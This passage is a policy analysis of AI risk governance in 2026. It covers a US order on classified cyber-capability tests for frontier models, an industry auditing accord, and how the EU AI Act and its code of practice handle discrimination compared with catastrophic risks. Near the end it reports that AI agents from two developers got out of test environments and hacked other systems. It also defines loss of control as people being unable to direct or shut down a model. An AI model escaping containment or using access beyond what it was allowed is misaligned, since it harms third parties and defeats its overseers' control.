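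NIST has continued to add to the framework while revising it. Its April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure is for operators of services such as power and water, where a failure could injure many people at once.

### The June 2026 order and the testing framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity. In it, he praises his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, but adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies that received instructions.

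*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the process should work. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and to choose a threshold. If a model reaches that threshold, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which would start with "trusted partners" chosen with the government.

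This is more specific than anything NIST suggested for either weapons or bias, because it combines a test, a threshold and a consequence. But the consequence is optional. The order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or approval, and Levi and colleagues find no penalty for companies that decline to take part, though they expect that such companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. A developer could therefore legally release a model the same day it crosses the government's threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

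The designation also depends on hacking ability alone. According to Levi and colleagues, the order has no parallel process for models that are unusually good at helping with biological weapons or for models that discriminate. At least in this order, the narrowing since 2024 has therefore affected some catastrophic risks as well as present harms. The Action Plan and NIST's renamed center still address biological risk.

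The White House said it had completed the testing framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the final version.

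There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing a test that consists of finding a particular flaw in a power company's software would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons apply less to the general procedure, such as who reviews the results and what happens when a developer disagrees. In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins could read NIST's draft and object to a single word in the name of a category. Outsiders could not see the text in 2026, so they could not object to its wording or tell whether the agencies had added risks beyond the hacking the order required them to test.

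### The September order and accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). This explains the phrase in NIST's October bulletin on technology risks. By the day after the signing, NIST's main AI web page, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, though it still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

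*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) pointed out that existing definitions stay in place until the law changes. The new term could still confuse readers of risk documents, because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and a federal agency may now use nearly the same word for software that sorts job applications.

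The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law "over time".

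Unlike NIST's profile, the accord is mainly about who checks a company's work. Long lists of risks don't make anyone in particular responsible for acting on them, and an outside auditor and a board committee could help with that. But an auditor can only judge controls against some standard. If a company's controls cover cyberattacks but not discrimination, an auditor could find that they work without ever examining a biased hiring tool. The reported commitments do not require testing for bias.

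Critics objected mostly to the lack of enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after several recent hacking incidents involving AI. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university, was more favorable and saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had previously committed to it, so the accord's value depends heavily on whether the audits are new and independent.

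The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Those standards will be the first real indication of which risks the auditors have to examine.

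## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Help with weapons fits the Act's definition fairly easily, but discrimination fits only on some readings. A systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older models discriminate too. The Act has separate rules for AI in hiring and lending, but in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

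### The definition, clause by clause

The duties on systemic risk concern general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a web page with the Act's official definitions, gives the wording of Article 3(65), which has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
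2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model and the people who use them.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model.

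The market requirement can be read to cover discrimination, because fundamental rights include the right not to suffer it, and the harm need not have happened yet. But lawmakers based the Act on the EU's power to harmonize its internal market, so a lawyer could argue that only commercial effects count. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, prefer a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal rules that make up the market. They would rather drop the requirement, though, since serious harm to people's rights may have little measurable effect on trade.

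### Which models have duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model comes under the rules if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The Commission estimates that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros, and notes that only a few companies currently develop such models.

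*Article 55* requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from hacking and theft. *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen especially before a model's first release. Article 55 sets no test score at which a developer must hold a model back.

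The Act's definition of a serious incident includes both a person's death and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to report illegal discrimination even if it never had to look for the problem beforehand.

### Weapons and discrimination in one recital

The Act begins with recitals, which explain lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. Recital 110 is the closest equivalent to NIST's list of twelve risks, but it includes loss of control, which NIST left out. Its risks include offensive hacking, disinformation, "unintended issues of control" and lower barriers to making CBRN weapons. It lists models that copy themselves directly before models that cause "harmful bias and discrimination".

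The recital also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A pathogen-design model is risky mainly because of what it can do, while a biased hiring model is risky mainly because of how many people it affects.

### A model that helps design a pathogen

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with more than 10^25 operations, and it is good at helping people design dangerous viruses. An outbreak would harm public health and disrupt the European economy, so the risk meets the market requirement. The harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so nobody needs to prove that an attack is likely. The ability could also spread along the value chain, since any research assistant that another company builds on the model might inherit it.

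The remaining question is whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Evidence that models give meaningful help has grown stronger since 2024, with newer models such as OpenAI's o3, although older chatbots could also answer questions about viruses. The size of the danger is uncertain, but it seems to grow with a model's abilities, so the chatbot plausibly satisfies all three parts of the definition.

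A specialized biology model might not count as general-purpose under the Act. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, though they acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much real danger yet. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3's training took about 10^24 operations, but the model generates protein sequences and structures rather than language.

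One argument for applying the systemic-risk rules to ESM3, a protein model, is that lawmakers named biological sequences among the types of data the Commission should consider when it designates a model. But the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. A model can therefore fall outside the rules because it is too specialized, even if it would help someone make a weapon.

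### A model that ranks job applicants unfairly

Suppose dozens of recruitment companies build screening tools on one leading model, and the model ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified people from other groups. This discrimination violates a fundamental right. Hacker and colleagues point out that it also affects the market, because biased hiring prevents employers from matching the right people to jobs. The flaw spreads from the model to every tool that relies on it.

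The phrase "specific to" makes it hard to classify bias as a systemic risk, because older and weaker models can also rank people unfairly. Research on whether bias grows as models advance is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite evidence that training on feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but also that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations, increases with size in some model families.

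Even perfect measurements would not settle the matter, because the answer depends on what one counts. Take these invented figures for qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group:

| | Older model | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants screened | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share unfairly rejected | 4% | 3% |
| People unfairly rejected | 40,000 | 300,000 |

The advanced model harms more than seven times as many people as the less advanced one because more employers use it. It is slightly fairer to any one applicant, so the risk would seem unrelated to advanced capabilities if we considered only that.

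Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, largely because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. This is a reasonable argument about harm, but it is harder to fit to the text of Article 3(65), which treats reach as part of the market impact requirement and says the risk itself must be specific to capabilities. A model's reach could be traced to its capabilities if employers chose it because it was unusually good at reading CVs, but the connection would be much weaker if they chose it because it was cheap.

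### Narrow and broad readings of "specific to"

The strictest reading of the phrase would exclude any type of risk that weaker models also pose. It would rule out discrimination, but also assistance with weapons and hacking, since older models can help with both to some extent. Developers would have hardly any risks left to assess.

On a more plausible narrow reading, a risk qualifies as systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models, even if weaker models pose some of it. Hacker and colleagues find good support for this in the Act, which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity and describes systemic risk as growing with capabilities. This reading also puts the burden on developers whose models add a new danger. The pathogen chatbot would qualify, but a hiring bias that is just as bad in older models would not, however many people it harmed. The baseline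 for this test is slightly older AI, whereas NIST compares AI with a world without it.

On the broad reading, a risk qualifies as systemic if it arises from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Generating text would count as such a capability, so discrimination could easily qualify. The best argument for this reading is that lawmakers put fundamental rights in the definition and discrimination in Recital 110, and it would be odd to name a risk that almost never qualifies. Article 51 also already limits the duties to advanced models, so there is little reason to apply the same standard again to each of their risks.

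Supporters of the narrow reading have a partial answer. Some threats to fundamental rights, such as voter manipulation, may well grow with capabilities, so the narrow reading does not make those words meaningless. A recital also cannot override the wording of an article.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading but think the comparison of risk levels fits the current law better. Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The European Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU's code of practice also omits discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory to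 its safety chapter must assess.

### The charge of conceptual error

Hacker and colleagues argue that the definition contains "a conceptual error". In their view, lawmakers confused the question of which risks are systemic with that of which developers should have extra duties. A modest model can do great damage if enough people use it. Their examples include image generators that are far from the most advanced but that people use to make fake nude pictures of real women. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can lose its classification when a better one comes out, even though it is as dangerous as before.

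One proposal would define systemic risk by the scale and severity of the harm, then limit the duties separately, for example by computing power or company size. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, explicitly including discrimination, and this requirement doesn't depend on smaller platforms being free of those risks.

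The criticism is persuasive, but correcting the definition would have a limited effect unless lawmakers also changed Article 51. The handful of companies with the most advanced models would have to assess discrimination, while a smaller model used in thousands of hiring tools would still be exempt.

Lawmakers did not change the definition of systemic risk when they amended the Act in 2026. They addressed fake nudes separately, by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and applies regardless of how advanced the underlying model is.

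### The separate rules for hiring and credit

The Act's main protection against discrimination applies to the finished AI system rather than the model inside it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) explains that the Act classifies models and systems independently. The developer of a leading model could therefore have to assess the model's systemic risks, while a recruitment company that builds on it follows the rules for "high-risk" systems.

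Annex III of the Act lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk. They include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives credit scoring as another example. A biased system can fall into this category without anyone showing that weaker systems are fairer, because the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities applies only to systemic risk.

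A company that sells a high-risk system must have procedures for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the company must also identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level before it can lawfully put the system on the market. An unacceptable risk of discrimination can therefore stop a release under these rules, but not under NIST's profile or Recital 110.

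Gasiola and colleagues find no official method for calculating risk under the Act, and warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose calculations that make their systems look safer. A company can also exempt its system from the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, though it must document its reasoning. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which would include most tools for ranking job applicants.

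### Two sets of dates

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a month earlier, lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices now apply from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules anyway would raise companies' costs too much.

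The duties on general-purpose models kept their earlier schedule. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives their start date as August 2, 2025, and RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, puts the start of fines a year later. The maximum fines are the same for both sets of rules, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems for hiring and credit |
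|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developer of the model | Company that supplies the tool |
| Duties begin | August 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 |
| Fines possible from | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products already on the market | Must comply by August 2, 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

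In December 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of a new model for not assessing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. No authority can fine a recruitment company under the high-risk rules for failing to test its tool for bias until almost a year later. Other EU laws still prohibit discrimination in hiring, but applicants who suspect discrimination may have no test results to use as evidence.

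The exemption for existing products could extend the gap much further. If a company first sells a screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies of the same design after the deadline without following the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but those for private employers have no final deadline. The exemption may matter less for software that companies redesign often, since a significant change ends it.

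The Omnibus immediately made one kind of bias testing easier. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer often needs data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. Lawmakers took an exception that had covered only suppliers of high-risk systems and extended it to developers of other systems and models, where the data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They also specified that the exception does not oblige these developers to look for bias.

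## How the EU code of practice treats discrimination and catastrophic risk

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to an optional list. Under the final text, each developer must consider discrimination and decide whether it is a systemic risk of its model.

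According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, independent experts prepared the code and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, have since confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and it applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

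### From compulsory to optional

Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the three drafts. The place of discrimination changed as follows:

| Version | Where discrimination appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | One of six compulsory risks | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" |
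| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | One of five compulsory risks | "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" |
| Third draft, March 11, 2025 | Optional list | "risk to non-discrimination" |
| Final text, July 10, 2025 | Example to use when compiling a list of possible risks | "non-discrimination" |

The first draft of the code listed discrimination alongside cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The drafters wrote this list before settling what makes a risk systemic, and they asked readers which criteria should decide that.

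The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out criteria for selecting risks. Several suited discrimination well, such as whether major international frameworks already recognized the risk and whether developers had some established way of assessing it. Others suited a pathogen better than a biased hiring tool, such as whether the harm was rapid or irreversible, or whether a small group of people could cause it.

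Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the compulsory list in this draft, with a fuller description. The drafters gave the example of a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to the many applications built on it. They excluded deliberate misuse, so an employer who told a model to reject women would not have counted. They also created a second, weaker list, "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, surveillance, sexual images of children and harm from "model malfunction or bias", so some harm from bias was already outside the compulsory list.

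The second draft would also have required developers to define and justify an unacceptable level of each risk they identified. A company would have had to state how much discrimination was too much, which NIST never suggested. Companies could have chosen the measure, so one could have described a harmful scenario instead of specifying a gap between groups. Even so, the requirement came close to setting a threshold at which bias would trigger action.

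Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers would commit to "selecting and further characterising" systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, report that this draft moved discrimination to the optional list and kept only four risks compulsory. Developers would have to define risk levels for those four but could choose whether to do so for any others. Two of the three authors belonged to the large working group that commented on the code, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

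Developers had to consider a risk on the optional list if it was reasonably foreseeable, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from CDT, the digital rights group where Lazaro Cabrera works. But they were to select it for further assessment only if it was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. CDT argued that this discouraged companies from assessing discrimination.

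### The four specified risks

The final text comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. They call the four compulsory risks "specified systemic risks" and define them roughly as follows:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop or much more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
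- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The code's definition of manipulation mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics". If a model were very good at writing propaganda aimed at one ethnic minority, its developer would have to assess that ability, but might not have to assess whether the model ranks members of that minority unfairly for jobs.

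### How a company identifies other risks

For any other risk, a company follows the steps in Measure 2.1 of the code, starting with a list of risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples that the company "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and economic security. The company must take account of published research, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

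The company then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Three characteristics are essential and match the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Six more "contribute", including whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, how fast it does harm, and how hard the harm is to undo. The code has no scoring rule for combining these characteristics. "Discriminatory bias" appears in a separate list of model tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk. After this analysis, the company decides which risks are systemic.

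If a provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must treat it much as it treats the risk from weapons. It develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It also sets criteria for acceptable risk, and it may proceed with the model only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable.

| | The four specified risks | Discrimination |
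|---|---|---|
| Must the company consider it? | Yes | Yes, when compiling its list |
| Must the company analyze it in full? | Always | Only if the company judges it systemic |
| How does the company decide what is acceptable? | Measurable levels of risk | Measurable levels, or other criteria if levels are unsuitable |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only if the company judges it systemic |

A company that signs the EU code of practice must give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A fairness team could use that commitment to argue for a larger budget, but only if the company had identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

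### Ending with no discrimination risk

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that it expects recruitment companies to use. Suppose also that studies found its previous model ranked qualified applicants from one ethnic group unfairly low 4% of the time, and that the developer expects a similar rate from the new model.

The developer puts discrimination on its initial list. Leaving it off would be hard to defend, because non-discrimination is one of the examples companies must draw upon. The developer accepts that unfair rankings would affect the labor market and spread to every tool built on the model, so two of the three essential characteristics are present. But older and weaker models rank people just as unfairly, so the developer concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and takes it off the list.

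Under the code, a developer can decide from a literature review that discrimination is not a systemic risk. It then has no further duty to write scenarios about discrimination or set a limit for it. It also need not run any bias tests, because the duty to evaluate a model covers only the risks that the developer has identified as systemic.

This decision would be lawful if the narrow reading of "specific to" is correct, and the Commission's guidelines tend to support that reading. But the code contains passages that the AI Office could use to challenge the decision. In the preamble, companies recognize that they should consider how fast people are adopting their models when they identify systemic risks. That supports counting a flaw that reaches millions of applicants as a systemic risk, even if it is no worse for each of them than before.

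The developer's answer could also depend on which bias it examined. CDT points to research on African American English, which language models often judge unfavorably. The research found that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against it. If the developer had evidence that unfair rankings rose from 4% to 6% as its models improved, it would struggle to say that the risk was unrelated to advanced capabilities. It would have that evidence about its own models only if it ran the test.

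### The record the company must leave

Before release, the developer must write a Model Report, and it must normally give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe how the developer looked for each of the five types of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must describe and justify the systemic risks it found. The code does not expressly require a written reason for each risk the developer considered and rejected.

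A separate commitment partly fills this gap. The code of practice (Samwald et al.) requires companies to track the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Dropping discrimination would surely be a key decision for a model that recruiters will use. But the company need not keep these records in one place and may compile them after the AI Office asks, so an official has to notice that discrimination is missing before asking why.

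Outsiders may learn less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code would give a rejected applicant no right to see why the developer set discrimination aside.

Discrimination could come up again after a model's release, since illegal discrimination can count as a serious incident. A company has 15 days to report such an incident after learning of its model's involvement, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company can also be required to update its Model Report and repeat the whole risk identification process. This safeguard is weaker for discrimination than for a cyberattack, because a rejected applicant may never find out that a model was involved, let alone which company developed it.

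### The lawmakers' letter

In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented EU governments during Spain's presidency. The others came from the center-right and the left. The eight objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and said the negotiators had never intended this.

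The lawmakers argued that the drafters had confused two steps. The Act uses a model's capabilities, or equivalent impact, to decide whether its developer has extra duties. A developer with those duties, the lawmakers said, must assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

The letter is good evidence of what some of the negotiators wanted but weaker evidence of what the law requires, because the text they agreed on includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Hacker and colleagues later found much the same confusion, but in the Act's own definition, and they held the lawmakers responsible.

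### Civil society's objections

Signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen, included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and 5Rights, a children's rights group. They complained that the third draft replaced a process of discovering risks with one in which companies picked them. Outside evaluators would then examine only the risks a company had already identified. A developer could also withhold information about discrimination from the companies building on its model, on the grounds that it had never selected that risk.

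The letter cited the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose first full edition came out in 2025. The letter quoted the report's finding that several harms from general-purpose AI "are already well established", including outputs biased against certain groups, and its mention of new evidence of subtler bias. The comparison was awkward for the drafters because Yoshua Bengio led the report and also chaired one of the code's working groups.

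The appeal shows that discrimination by these models is real and that leading scientists took it seriously, but not that it is specific to the most advanced models, which was the drafters' legal point. The argument would also be harder to make today, since the 2026 edition of the same report dropped bias and concentrated on frontier risks.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to illustrate another problem. Researchers testing R1 had found risks of harmful bias. The model appeared to fall below the Act's computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk because so many people used it. If DeepSeek then signed the code as drafted, it would have to assess the risk of weapons but would not have to assess bias, even though the risk from bias came mainly from the wide use that had led to the designation.

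The final text addressed some of these objections. Companies must now follow a set procedure to look for risks to fundamental rights, and describe that search to the AI Office. If they find that discrimination is a systemic risk, they must decide how much of that risk is acceptable, a step the third draft might have let them skip. But the final text did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, and the Commission endorsed the code in that form.

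### Why the drafters narrowed the list

The chairs' main reason was the wording of the Act. *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes a statement the chairs issued with the final text. In it, they wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

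This is a reasonable interpretation of the law, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the same definition was in force when the first two drafts listed discrimination as compulsory. The drafters reprinted it in the second draft and named it among their criteria for choosing the five risks.

They also argued, in a passage of the third draft quoted by CDT, that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU rules on data protection and online platforms. This argument has some merit, because a recruitment company knows which jobs its tool will fill and which applicants it will rank, while the developer of the underlying model can only guess.

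CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require a company to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If bias in a hiring tool comes from a model the company bought, redesigning the tool may not remove it. The third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share that information with the companies that buy their models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from very large online platforms and search engines.

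The code leaves discrimination partly to the rules for hiring and credit tools, which do not yet apply. The drafters' argument for this approach has become weaker since lawmakers postponed those rules.

Another reason was convenience for companies. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the drafters wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Familiar rules are cheaper to follow, and companies may be more willing to sign them. But those frameworks mostly dealt with catastrophic risks. If the drafters started from them, companies' earlier choices about which risks to assess helped determine which risks the code would require them to assess.

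Critics suspected that industry pressure was behind the change. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a March 2025 workshop where a participant argued for reducing requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker. The joint letter warned that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the code down so that more companies would sign. Neither document identifies a company that asked the drafters to remove discrimination.

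Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, had wanted a different emphasis. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, the company predicted that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" would probably go under-resourced because of the effort devoted to other categories. Fairness advocates usually make the dilution argument this way, saying that speculative risks take resources from documented ones. The company returned to the subject in *EU AI Act* (2025), where it objected that the third draft had enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It also worried about what the draft would mean for smaller developers.

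### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has therefore agreed to assess the four specified risks and to look for others, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. Companies that have not signed can still face fines under the Act, and the Commission could in principle apply a broader view of systemic risk to them than the one in the code.

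The frameworks companies published before the code was finished said little about fundamental rights. The letter *Civil society's urgent warning* reviewed the frameworks the drafters had cited, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It found that all but one failed to "meaningfully address" human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. The signatories were campaigning to change the code, so they had a reason to judge the frameworks strictly, but anyone can easily check the documents for these omissions.

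Google and the other signatories have since had to adopt frameworks that follow the code, but these frameworks need not mention discrimination. A framework must explain how a company decides whether systemic risks are acceptable, so a company that identifies only the four specified risks can comply with a framework that covers only those four.

Companies that signed the code also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply it consistently. The taskforce's third meeting dealt with forecasting future capabilities and identifying scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Manipulation, like discrimination, is hard to define and measure, but companies and officials are working out together how to assess it because it is on the compulsory list.

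### The Commission's first cases

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and its first known inquiries concern catastrophic risks. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

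Those incidents involve two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the Act exempts research, so the cases may depend on when a model becomes subject to the law rather than on how well the companies assessed the risk. Neither the reported questions nor the planned investigations concern discrimination.

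The Commission had good reason to begin with agents that broke into other organizations' computers, and that choice is weak evidence of how it would treat a biased model. A discrimination case would be harder to bring, because officials would first have to show that the company was wrong to decide that no assessment was necessary. Every company that signed the code has promised to assess the specified risks, so officials can ask to see those assessments.

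## The G7 code of conduct and China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The EU code of practice helps companies comply with a law that carries fines. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct in October 2023 that is not tied to any such law. It relies on developers to describe publicly how they follow the code. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, is also only guidance, but companies must satisfy separate Chinese rules and tests, which cover some of the same risks, before they offer a chatbot to the public. At the end of 2025, those tests covered discrimination but not loss of control.

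### Seven risks "as appropriate"

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 voluntary actions. Under the first, developers test their systems before and after release and "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate":

1. CBRN risks, such as making weapons easier for non-state groups to develop.
2. Offensive hacking.
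3. Risks to health and safety, including AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure.
4. Models that copy themselves or train other models.
5. Risks to society, communities and individuals, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
6. Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation.
7. A chain reaction that could harm an entire city, community or field of activity.

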